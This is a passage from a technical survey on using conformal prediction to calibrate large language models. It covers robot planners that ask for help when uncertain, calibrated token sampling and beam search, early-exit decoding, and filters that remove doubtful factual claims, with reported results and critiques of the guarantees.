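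### Reasoning before the choice

Liang and colleagues tried to improve the probabilities themselves. Their method, introspective planning, first builds a collection of worked examples. For each example, the LLM is given the correct options and explains why they are correct. For each new instruction, the program adds the three most similar examples to the prompt, and the LLM reasons about the new case before it chooses a letter. Calibration works as in KnowNo.

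They also measured two kinds of mistake that the help rate hides, asking about a clear instruction and acting wrongly without asking. The results for GPT-4 on 200 household instructions were:

| Method | Success | Help rate | Asked when the instruction was clear | Wrong when acting without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo (85% target) | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning (85% target) | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
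| Introspective planning, no calibration | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The calibrated version saved 14.5 points of help compared with KnowNo, mostly by asking fewer needless questions.

KnowNo nearly met its 85% target, but it was wrong in more than a third of the cases in which it acted without asking (last column). This error rate matters to anyone who plans to leave the robot unattended. The target does not limit errors in these cases separately, just as it does not for one-letter sets in exams.

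The version without calibration, which asks the LLM to list all valid options, did best on almost every measure. This is probably partly because an 85% target is too low for a model that can reach 96.5%. Another reason is that the letter probabilities must add up to one, so two equally good drinks have to split the probability between them. Liang and colleagues tried calibrating on whole sets of valid options instead, but the prediction sets were too large. Calibration still offers a guarantee and an adjustable error rate, but the better prompt was more useful here.

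### Teams of robots

KnowNo could plan for a team by treating it as one robot whose action combines the actions of all its members. If each robot has 28 possible actions, two robots have 784 combinations and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹. Asking the LLM to propose four combinations avoids having to consider them all, but the proposals are less likely to include a valid one as the team grows. With GPT-3.5, they included a valid combination at 95% of steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten.

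*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents S-ATLAS, a planner in which robots choose their actions in turn. An LLM scores 28 possible actions for one robot at a time, given what the others have already chosen. A mission's score comes from its least certain decision across all robots and steps. When a prediction set contains several actions, the robots can first try choosing in a different order, and they ask a person for help only if that fails.

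In tests, S-ATLAS planned 110 simulated household missions for teams of up to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90% correct plans, 94.6% of the plans were correct and the robots asked for help with 4.4% of decisions. At a 95% target, 96.6% were correct and the robots asked for help with 8.1% of decisions. With Llama-2-7B, a small open model, they asked for help with 25% of decisions at the 90% target and 40% at the 95% target.

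For two robots with Llama-3-8B and a 90% target, S-ATLAS had a help rate of 8%, compared with 30% for joint planning. Some of this gap may come from how help requests are counted, because one joint decision covers both robots. If each robot asks 8% of the time, at least one asks at no more than 16% of steps, still well below 30%.

This comparison used only 20 missions, with 20 calibration sequences for each. The larger test used 30 calibration sequences per mission and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. A user with a single calibration set of 30 would see less stable results, because at a 90% target the coverage from one such set has a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

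### Translating instructions into logic

Many robots have planners that take formal instructions and produce plans that provably satisfy them. These instructions are often formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes "eventually the robot picks up the red box, and eventually after that the robot is in storage and puts the box down". Writing such formulas takes expertise, so *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to translate instructions from everyday language into formulas.

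The program builds the translation one piece at a time. For each piece, it samples several answers from an LLM, groups those with the same meaning and uses each group's frequency as its probability. If the prediction set contains several pieces, a second LLM produces its own set, and the program keeps only the pieces in both. If more than one is left, it asks the user. The overlap contains the right piece only if both sets do, so the calibration has to allow for errors by either model.

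Adding the second LLM cut the share of formulas that needed a user's help from 36.5% to 4%. In one test, the method translated 99% of new instructions correctly with a help rate of 0.378%. The guarantee covers only the translation, but a formal planner can then find a plan without relying on an LLM.

In HERACLES, an earlier planner by Jun Wang, Jiaming Tong and colleagues, the user writes a formula that fixes the order of the subtasks but describes each subtask in ordinary language. A formal planner selects the next subtask, an LLM plans the actions for it, and conformal prediction determines when the LLM needs help. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) extends the work on translation with a check of the formula's meaning.

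### Driving

*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applied the multiple-choice method to cars. One LLM proposes several paths and a second assigns probabilities to them. If the prediction set contains one path, the car takes it. If it contains several similar paths, the car takes the one with the lowest predicted risk of collision. If the paths differ widely, or the set is empty, a human takes over.

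The method reportedly had up to 70% fewer collisions than other planners and 77% less planning uncertainty. These figures come from fully autonomous driving, so they don't measure how much human help the method saves.

Doula and colleagues also state a theorem that the chosen path is safe with probability at least 1 − α, which is a stronger claim than KnowNo's. The theorem assumes that the driving data contain only safe paths, although human drivers make mistakes. Conformal prediction guarantees at most that the set contains a safe path, so to cover the path the car picks, the theorem also assumes that similar paths are equally safe. But a difference of half a metre can determine whether a car hits a cyclist. The first LLM also has to propose a safe path, and the method has no "option not listed here" for when it doesn't.

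*ENCP* (2026) extends conformal prediction to robots that follow written directions using camera images.

### Training for smaller sets

All these methods leave the LLM as it is and calibrate it afterwards. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, instead fine-tuned a model to produce smaller sets. Besides the usual training loss, they used a penalty that applies when the right action passes the threshold and a wrong one does too:

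penalty = max(p_rival − δ, 0) if p_right ≥ δ, and 0 otherwise

Here δ is the probability threshold and p_rival is the highest probability among the wrong actions. If δ = 0.20 and p_rival = 0.30, the penalty is 0.10. The actual training uses a smooth version of the condition. If the right action is missing from the set, only the usual loss applies, so the model first learns to predict the right action and then to rule out alternatives. The threshold depends on the model, so the program recalculates it regularly during training.

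They trained Gemma3-1B, a very small model, to move around a simulated grid and handle keys, balls and boxes. The table compares it with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Coverage target | Help rate, ordinary | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Missions without help, ordinary | Missions without help, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
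| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

The penalty lowers the help rate by about three percentage points at most targets but by only one at the strictest. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement, since the original model needed help at every step. These rates are per step, so they look lower than per-task rates. At the 95% target, the fine-tuned robot asked for help at fewer than one step in ten, but it needed help at least once in half the missions.

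The planner succeeded much more often than the target required, for instance 97% of the time when the target was 85%. This is probably because many missions have several solutions, so a plan can succeed without matching the one on record. The help rates in the first row are therefore for a planner that succeeds far more than 85% of the time.

### Invented tasks and changing surroundings

Most of these tests use scenarios that the researchers generated. KnowNo's simulated tasks, for example, come from templates involving three blocks and three bowls. The calibration and test tasks come from the same generator, so a success rate near the target is expected.

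The rates at which robots ask for help are more informative, but they depend on how ambiguous the researchers made the instructions. In KnowNo's simulations with a target success rate of 85%, the robot asked for help with 18% of instructions that used unusual words, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and 69% of those with vague directions. It would ask less often in a household that gives mostly clear instructions. The reduction in requests compared with a baseline on the same tasks is more reliable than the rates themselves, though it also varies.

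Some evidence suggests that coverage holds when tasks change moderately. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions. Against an 85% target, it succeeded in 85% with GPT-4 and 80% with GPT-3.5. CoFineLLM's model reached 98.1% against a 95% target on 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, using a threshold from the original grid. But the same researchers designed the old and new tasks, and real homes may differ more. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect calibration tasks in its user's home. Labelling 400 scenarios took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

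Within a single task, the guarantee holds even though a robot's actions change what it meets next, because the proof follows the task only until the first miss. The proof no longer applies if the robot chooses the right action but carries it out badly. If it drops an egg, for example, the next scene is unlike anything in the calibration data. The experiments hardly tested this, because the gripper failed only once in KnowNo's 50 trials of the sorting test, and the kitchen tasks, where failures were common, had only one step. The guarantee would cover such scenes if the calibration sequences included failed attempts, labelled with the right way to recover.

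A robot's actions in one task can also affect later tasks. If it puts the soda in the top drawer today, "get the soda" requires something different tomorrow, and a user who is tired of its questions may start to word instructions differently. KnowNo, S-ATLAS and CoFineLLM all assume that each task is an independent draw from one distribution. The tasks given to a robot over months in one home will not meet that assumption exactly, so its owner would have to keep checking its success rate and recalibrate when the rate falls.

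## Choosing the next token

A robot can ask its user about any of the few decisions it makes per task, but an LLM makes a hundred or more decisions when writing a paragraph, too many to ask the user about each one. Instead, a program picks each token, usually at random from a shortlist that is much like a prediction set.

### Nucleus sampling

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token, known as greedy search, works well for translation but tends to produce dull, repetitive prose. Drawing from the whole vocabulary often produces gibberish, because the thousands of improbable tokens together have a substantial probability.

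Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to add up to one, and draws the next token from the set. A common value of p is 0.9. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as the default in deployed conversational systems.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", and the vocabulary has only five tokens:

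| Token | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| pot | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| mug | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| sink | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| bowl | 0.03 | 1.00 |

With p = 0.9, the set is {cup, pot, mug}, and the program draws these words with probabilities 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18. Adaptive prediction sets are built the same way, with the running total as the score and a calibrated cut-off in place of p. But here the user chose 0.9 without calibration, and the words' total probability before rescaling, 0.91, is the model's own estimate. If the model is overconfident, such sets may include the human writer's word only 80% of the time. Calibration might show that 90% coverage needs a cut-off of 0.95, which would add "sink" to the set.

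### Overconfident models

In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) measured this gap for OPT, a family of open models from Meta, in sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran the models on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia and, at each of 245,923 positions, compared the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text (the reference token).

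The models were overconfident at every coverage level, so the cut-off had to be higher than the target coverage. Calibration became moderately worse with model size.

The error also depended on the entropy of the model's probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues sorted the positions by entropy into ten equal groups and calibrated each group separately. Overconfidence was greatest at low entropy, where the model seems most certain. Overconfidence was especially common when the reference token was a function word, such as "of" or "the", because the model concentrates its probability on fewer of these words than writers use. Their conformal version of nucleus sampling computes the entropy at each step and sets p to the cut-off for the matching group.

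### Tokens that depend on one another

Neighbouring tokens are not exchangeable. If the model misidentifies the topic of a sentence, it may give low probabilities to several reference tokens in a row, so 245,923 positions provide less evidence than 245,923 independent examples would. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a theorem for sequences whose distant parts are nearly independent. Under the theorem, coverage falls by an amount that depends on how quickly the dependence fades, but nobody knows that amount for language. As a check, the team repeated the calibration with one random token per sentence, which removes most of the dependence, and got similar cut-offs.

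Another problem is that the model continues human text during calibration but its own text during generation, where one odd choice can lead to a context unlike any in the calibration data. KnowNo's proof avoids the same difficulty by following each task only until the first miss, but that approach does not work for free text, which has no single right sequence to follow.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how much coverage can drop, whatever the dependence between examples. The user gives each calibration example i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, higher for examples that probably resemble the new one. The example's share of the total is

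w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

and the rest goes to an infinitely high score. The cut-off follows from these shares as in the correction for covariate shift. Then

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ)

where the sum runs over the n calibration examples. Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new one swapped. The function d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

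Suppose a developer has 10 recent calibration examples and 9 old ones. Swapping a recent example with the new one leaves the distribution unchanged, while swapping an old one shifts it by a distance of 0.3. With equal weights, coverage can drop by up to 9/20 × 0.3, or 13.5 percentage points. If each old example gets a weight of 0.2 and each recent one keeps a weight of 1, the weights add up to 12.8, including 1 for the new example. The largest possible drop is then 9 × 0.2/12.8 × 0.3, or 4.2 points.

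If the data are exchangeable, all the distances are zero and weighting does not reduce coverage. Barber and colleagues stress that the bound is meaningless when the distances are large. Setting all the weights to zero removes the loss of coverage, but then every set contains every answer. Nobody can compute the distances for text, so the bound is mainly a guide to which examples to trust. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to other losses.

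### Cut-offs from similar contexts

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, base the weights on similarity of context:

1. Run the model over the calibration texts. At each position, store its internal representation of the context (a list of numbers) and the score of the reference token.
2. When the model writes, find the 100 stored representations z₁, …, z₁₀₀ nearest to the current one, z.
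3. Give neighbour k the weight exp(−‖z − z_k‖²/τ), where ‖z − z_k‖ is the distance and τ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.
4. Compute the weighted cut-off, build an adaptive prediction set and draw the next token from it.

At α = 0.1, the 100 weights must add up to at least 9. Otherwise the infinite score has more than 10% of the total weight, and the prediction set is the whole vocabulary. Contexts unlike anything in the calibration data therefore get very large sets.

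These weights depend on the data, whereas the theorem requires fixed ones. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments. They tested translation with M2M100, a multilingual model, and open text with OPT, which they calibrated on Wikipedia and tested on other web pages. The table shows coverage at a 90% target, followed by the average share of the vocabulary in the set:

| Task and model size | Nucleus sampling | Entropy groups | Nearest neighbours |
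|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 400M | 92.1%, 48% | 99.5%, 94% | 83.3%, 17% |
| German to English, 1.2B | 83.4%, 38% | 99.9%, 99% | 88.7%, 25% |
| Japanese to English, 400M | 92.6%, 54% | 99.5%, 96% | 84.7%, 18% |
| Japanese to English, 1.2B | 79.6%, 42% | 100.0%, 99% | 89.0%, 30% |
| Open text, 350M | 89.1%, 5% | 99.1%, 90% | 94.3%, 17% |
| Open text, 1.3B | 89.5%, 5% | 99.1%, 88% | 95.4%, 20% |

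For translation, the nearest-neighbour sets were the smallest, but their coverage was 1 to 7 percentage points below the target. For open text, plain nucleus sampling had average coverage within a point of the target, with much smaller sets. But when Ulmer and colleagues grouped predictions by set size, nucleus sampling with the larger OPT model had 0% coverage in its worst group, compared with 83% for nearest neighbours. Some of these groups may contain very few tokens.

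The results for entropy groups are suspicious because the method covered 99% at a 90% target by returning nearly the whole vocabulary. A calibrated method should not do this, so the test may have used an unfavourable implementation of Ravfogel and colleagues' method. The nearest-neighbour results seem sensitive to settings. In further tests of the smaller translation model, with the same target and number of neighbours, coverage was 94.4% for German and 74.5% for Japanese.

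Ulmer and colleagues also added random noise to the representations to imitate unfamiliar data. The nearest-neighbour sets grew and their coverage stayed close to the target, while nucleus sampling lost coverage on open text. This is the best evidence for the method, although artificial noise may not resemble a real change of topic or style.

### Coverage of one word among many good ones

All these coverage figures come from feeding the model human text and checking whether its prediction set contains the next token. They don't apply to free generation, which has no reference token to check against.

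Even with human text, the reference is only one of many possible continuations. As with missing words, calibration counts a set of good alternatives as a miss if it omits the word the author chose. It then raises the cut-off to include more of the authors' words, some of them very improbable. Nucleus sampling was designed to leave out improbable tokens because they spoil the text, so high coverage can require a larger set when good writing requires a smaller one.

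Coverage is more clearly useful when a person chooses from the set. Ulmer and colleagues mention translation software that suggests the next word. But OPT has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a set with even 17% of them would contain more than 8,000, too many for anyone to choose from. M2M100's vocabulary is larger still.

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) reports much smaller sets for Gemma-2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. For the first token of answers to reading questions, ordinary adaptive sets averaged 847 tokens. Removing tokens that never received an appreciable probability reduced the average to 142, and sharpening the remaining probabilities reduced it to 4.3, with 89.7% coverage. For "The capital of France is", the set was {Paris, the, a, located}. All four can continue the sentence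 truthfully, but "the" and "a" can also lead to a false statement, so the set is weak evidence of whether the model can give the right answer.

The figure of 4.3 needs confirmation. When Kotla and Kotla sharpened the probabilities without removing any tokens, coverage was only 76.4%. Calibration on 3,000 examples should give about 90% coverage however sharp the probabilities are, provided the same sharpening is applied to the calibration and test examples. The low coverage therefore suggests a mistake in the procedure.

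Calibrated sampling has hardly changed the quality of the text. Ravfogel and colleagues had OPT-350M continue 1,000 web texts and scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing on a scale from 0 to 1. Conformal sampling scored 0.933 and ordinary nucleus sampling 0.920. On BERTScore, which measures similarity to the original continuation, conformal sampling scored slightly lower, at 0.840 against 0.843. Ulmer and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.92 on MAUVE for both OPT models and nucleus sampling 0.91, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

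For German to English, the smaller translation model scored 27.65 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, with nearest neighbours and 27.63 with nucleus sampling. Beam search, which doesn't sample, scored 28.53. Ulmer and colleagues sharpened the probabilities so strongly for this test that one token usually had nearly all the probability, so the set had little influence. Even without sharpening, a larger set changes few choices. In the tea example, adding "sink" would affect about one draw in sixteen.

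A larger set may not be the right response to uncertainty. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) argues that a model solving reasoning problems should sample from fewer tokens when its confidence is low, since the extra candidates are mostly wrong. One of its methods estimates from data how often the first, second or third most probable token is correct at each level of confidence, and excludes ranks that are rarely correct. The method has no coverage guarantee, but it measures correctness, which is closer to what the user of a reasoning model wants.

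### Keeping several sequences

Coverage is easier to interpret when there is one right output, such as the sum of two numbers. Programs often handle such tasks with beam search, which extends several partial sequences one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of the best. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) developed two conformal versions of beam search.

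The simpler method runs an ordinary beam search and calibrates a cut-off for the finished sequences. It can't recover an answer that the search has already discarded. In the chemistry test, a beam of five sequences contained the right answer only 64% of the time, so no cut-off could give coverage above that.

The other version calibrates every step. It sets the first cut-off so that about a fraction α of the calibration sequences score below it, discards those sequences, and repeats this at the next token with the rest. During generation, it keeps every partial sequence that passes the cut-off for that step, so the size of the beam varies. After L steps, the correct sequence is still in the beam with probability at least (1 − α)^L. This guarantee holds even when tokens depend on each other, because each calibration example is a whole sequence and the correct partial sequence stays in the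 beam until it first falls below a cut-off.

Deutschmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks with versions of T5, a Google model. One task was adding whole numbers, in up to 5 steps. The other was predicting the product of a chemical reaction, written as a string of symbols, in up to 50 steps.

| Task | Coverage per step | Guarantee for the sequence | Measured coverage | Sequences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
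| Addition | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| Addition | 98% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 4.8 |
| Addition | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Chemistry | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |
| Chemistry | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |

For addition, an ordinary beam of five also contained the right answer 96.1% of the time, so the conformal version needed about twice as many sequences for the same coverage. It did better in chemistry, where an average of 4.1 sequences gave nearly the same coverage as an ordinary beam of ten (69.9%). Varying the number of sequences probably helps more when some problems are much harder than others.

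Coverage of the whole sequence falls with each added step, as it does for word tags, which makes the method impractical for long texts. At 99% per step, the guarantee for 200 tokens is only 13%. *CoVeR* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the cut-offs for all steps together, so that at least 1 − α of the calibration sequences pass every one. It also groups tokens with similar score distributions and gives each group its own cut-off, so that common tokens don't determine the cut-off for rare ones.

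Chen and colleagues prove that, for sequences of any length, coverage approaches at least 1 − α as the calibration set grows. But with a limited calibration set, their bound contains an error term for every step and token group, so the guarantee weakens for longer sequences. They offer no experiments in support of the method.

### Using fewer layers for easy tokens

Calibration can also determine how much computation each token gets. An LLM processes text through a stack of layers, and for an easy token the first few may be enough to give the right answer. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) introduced CALM, a method that extends early stopping from text classification to generation.

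After each layer, CALM computes the gap between the probabilities of the two leading tokens. If the gap reaches a threshold, CALM takes the leading token and skips the remaining layers. Later tokens may need the representations from those layers, so CALM copies the last one it computed to each skipped layer. The threshold starts high and can fall as the text grows, because an early mistake affects more of the output.

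CALM doesn't need exchangeable tokens, because its calibration examples are whole prompts, which are independent of one another, and its loss compares whole outputs. It also calibrates on text generated by the model, which avoids the mismatch between human and generated contexts. The user can define the loss as either the difference between the shortened model's output and the full model's, which requires no reference answers, or the increase in error against a reference answer. Learn-then-Test tries thresholds from the strictest downwards and, with 95% probability over the calibration data, keeps the average loss below the chosen tolerance.

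Schuster and colleagues tested CALM on a T5 model with eight layers in the part that writes the output. The table shows the average number of layers per token and the estimated speed-up:

| Loss and tolerance | News summaries | English to French | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from full output, 0.1 | 5.73, 1.4× | 3.35, 2.0× | 1.65, 1.6× |
| Difference from full output, 0.25 | 2.62, 2.6× | 1.76, 2.8× | 1.03, 1.9× |
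| Increase in error, 0.02 | 3.75, 2.0× | 3.19, 2.1× | 1.65, 1.6× |
| Increase in error, 0.05 | 1.73, 3.5× | 1.96, 2.7× | 1.65, 1.6× |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the summaries could lose about an eighth of their score, because the full model's summaries scored only about 0.38 on the measure of word overlap used here. The faster method can also require more computation. Comparing the leading tokens requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary after every layer, and for summaries this roughly doubled the number of arithmetic operations in the part of the model that writes the text. The program still finished sooner because it could do much of that work in parallel.

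With a perfect rule for when to stop, the model would have used about 1.5 layers per token for summaries, with almost no loss of quality. Like the other methods for saving computation, CALM limits only how much worse the output can be than the full model's.

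## Open-ended answers, factual claims and quality scores

Someone who asks an LLM a question wants the whole answer to be right, however it is worded. A program can't check every possible answer against a cut-off, but it can sample a few and use a calibrated rule to decide whether to draw another, delete some claims or decline to answer.

### Sampling until an answer is acceptable

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build a prediction set by sampling:

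1. The LLM writes an answer.
2. The program discards the answer if the LLM gives it too low a probability (adjusted for length) or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise the answer joins the set.
3. The program stops when a confidence score for the whole set reaches a threshold, or after 20 samples.

*An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) describes this as a calibrated form of rejection sampling. The set only has to contain one acceptable answer. If each sample independently had a 40% chance of being acceptable, five samples would be enough for a 10% error rate, because all five would fail only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. In practice, the chance is unknown and differs between questions, so the program estimates confidence from the probabilities of the sampled answers.

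Calibration has to set three thresholds at once (for quality, similarity and stopping), so it uses Learn-then-Test. It uses part of the calibration data to find promising combinations of thresholds and the rest to test them in order. Among the combinations that pass, the program picks the one that best balances set size against the number of unnecessary samples.

Calibration also needs an automatic test of what is acceptable:

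| Task | Model | An answer is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | it matches a reference answer exactly, apart from articles, capitals and punctuation |
| News summaries | T5-XL | its word overlap with a human summary (ROUGE-L) is at least 0.35 |
| Chest X-ray reports | An image model with GPT-2 | a classifier gives it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report |

The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all three tasks. For trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets that were, averaged over error rates, less than half the size of those from a rule that always drew the same number of samples. For the longer texts, the fixed-number rule gave sets of similar size but wasted more samples.

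The limit of 20 samples makes strict targets impossible to meet. If none of the 20 samples is acceptable for 30% of questions, no combination of thresholds can bring the error rate below 30%. The same problem pushed coverage below the target when Ye and colleagues sampled 20 answers to trivia questions. Here, the threshold tests find no valid combination, so the user learns that the target is too strict. The acceptability criteria are also rather crude, since a summary can share many words with a human one and still contain a false statement.

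Quach and colleagues also calibrated a filter to help the user find the good answer in the set. It picks out individual sentences, such as findings in an X-ray report, so that they are all right with a chosen probability.

### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that returns a single answer with its doubtful claims deleted. This answer is like a prediction set because a vague statement stands for all the more specific statements that imply it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is right for any birthplace in Kentucky, so it is less likely to be wrong than an answer that names the farm. Deleting claims makes an answer vaguer in the same way.

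In their implementation, GPT-4 writes the answer, splits it into separate claims and later merges those that remain. To measure confidence in a claim, the program has GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them contain the claim. Suppose an LLM has made five claims about Marie Curie, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
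| She was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | Yes |
| She won a Nobel Prize in physics | 0.90 | Yes |
| She won a Nobel Prize in chemistry | 0.85 | Yes |
| She died in Paris | 0.60 | No |
| She had two daughters | 0.45 | Yes |

The program keeps the claims whose confidence is above the cut-off. If this answer were a calibration example, its nonconformity score would be 0.60, the highest confidence among its false claims, because that is the lowest cut-off that removes them all. An answer without false claims scores 0. The program calculates the cut-off from these scores in the usual way.

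Now suppose this is a new answer and there are 19 calibration answers. At α = 0.2, the cut-off is the 16th smallest score, say 0.50. The program deletes only the claim about the daughters, which is true, and leaves the false one. This is one of the errors the 20% rate allows. At α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, say 0.70, and three true claims remain. At α = 0.05, the cut-off is the largest score, say 0.97, and no claims remain.

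All the remaining claims are right in at least 1 − α of answers on average. Each answer counts as one example, so its claims may depend on one another, as may the words in a sentence when a tagger is calibrated on whole sentences.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets by hand. The figures for claims kept are approximate:

| Dataset | Answers without errors, before | After | Claims kept |
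|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Search-engine questions (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% | Three quarters |
| Maths problems (MATH) | 75% | 90% | 90% |

At the 80% target, the method removed about half the claims from most biographies, rather than just removing every claim from the difficult ones. For instance, in a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the outline of his career. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share of correct answers closely followed the target. But each split left only 25 answers for calibration, and results from single splits had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

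### Guarantees for each topic

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, objected that the guarantee holds only on average over topics and that the filter deletes too much.

Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, then filtered out claims with low confidence scores. When they used the same cut-off for everyone, the error rate varied with the number of views a person's page had received. They also tried letting the cut-off depend on features of the question, fitting it by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile as ordinary regression estimates an average. If the features mark groups, the guarantee holds within each group, even when groups overlap. With this change, the filter kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. However,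 the guarantee for biographies allowed up to three false claims in each, because the confidence scores were too poor for a stricter guarantee to leave much text.

To address the second objection, they used medical questions and combined four confidence scores into one, with weights that maximise the number of claims kept. At a 90% target, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%, so most were still removed.

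They then let the target vary by question. The program chooses a level that should leave at least 70% of the claims and reports that level to the user. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target would have removed almost everything, whereas a 63% target left the answer nearly intact. That leaves about a one-in-three chance of an error, which is high for a medical answer, but the user is told the risk. The reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and agreed well with the observed rates.

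The observed rates depend on who checks the claims. GPT-3.5 compared them with reference answers, some of which an LLM had written, so the guarantee is about whether claims agree with those references, not whether they are medically true.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also calibrates by group and uses several LLMs. It stresses that, even with a valid guarantee, the number of claims kept depends on the quality of the scores.

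### Keeping an argument intact

Deleting claims one at a time can remove a step that the rest of an argument depends on. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, where the step "p² is even" is justified only if the earlier step p² = 2q² is kept.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) requires each step kept in a solution to follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the steps kept before it. GPT-4o first identifies which steps depend on which. For each possible cut-off, the program removes the steps whose risk exceeds it, then every step that depends on a removed one. Calibration uses these pruned solutions.

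On maths problems, 90% of the filtered solutions met this stricter standard when the filter kept close to 80% of the steps, and 85% met it when the filter kept nearly 90%. The claim-by-claim filter missed its targets under this standard. But an error-free solution can still stop before the final answer. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the claim-by-claim filter.

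Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave these partial solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. At the 90% target, this reduced the model's error rate from 28% to 11%, while starting from solutions filtered claim by claim reduced it to 17%. The method suits only texts whose steps build on each other. GPT-4o's dependency graphs for biographies made no sense, and GPT-4o also had trouble with long solutions.

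### Answers with nothing left

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct under all these guarantees. A program could meet a 90% target by deleting everything in a random 90% of answers. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that outputs may be empty, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues make the same point about trivial guarantees.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and the share of those answers that are free of errors. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and gives them to the LLM with the question. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes such figures for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The last column follows from the others:

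| Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported | Answers empty or fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| 85% | 72.2% | 53.0% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 41.3% | 85.2% | 90.9% |
| 95% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 88.5% | 97.6% |

The guarantee applies to the last column, which meets every target. But the user sees only the non-empty answers, which fall short of every target. Raising the target from 80% to 95% also cuts the share of questions that get a fully supported answer from 62% to 19%.

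Filtering can still remove most answers, even with a newer model. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested systems in which the LLM decides what to look up. On Natural Questions with a 95% target, GPT-6 Luna had an answer left after filtering for only 17% of questions, and Llama-3.1-8B for 21%. Of GPT-6 Luna's remaining answers, 89% were fully supported, up from 65% without filtering. Both models kept far more answers on trivia questions at the same strict targets.

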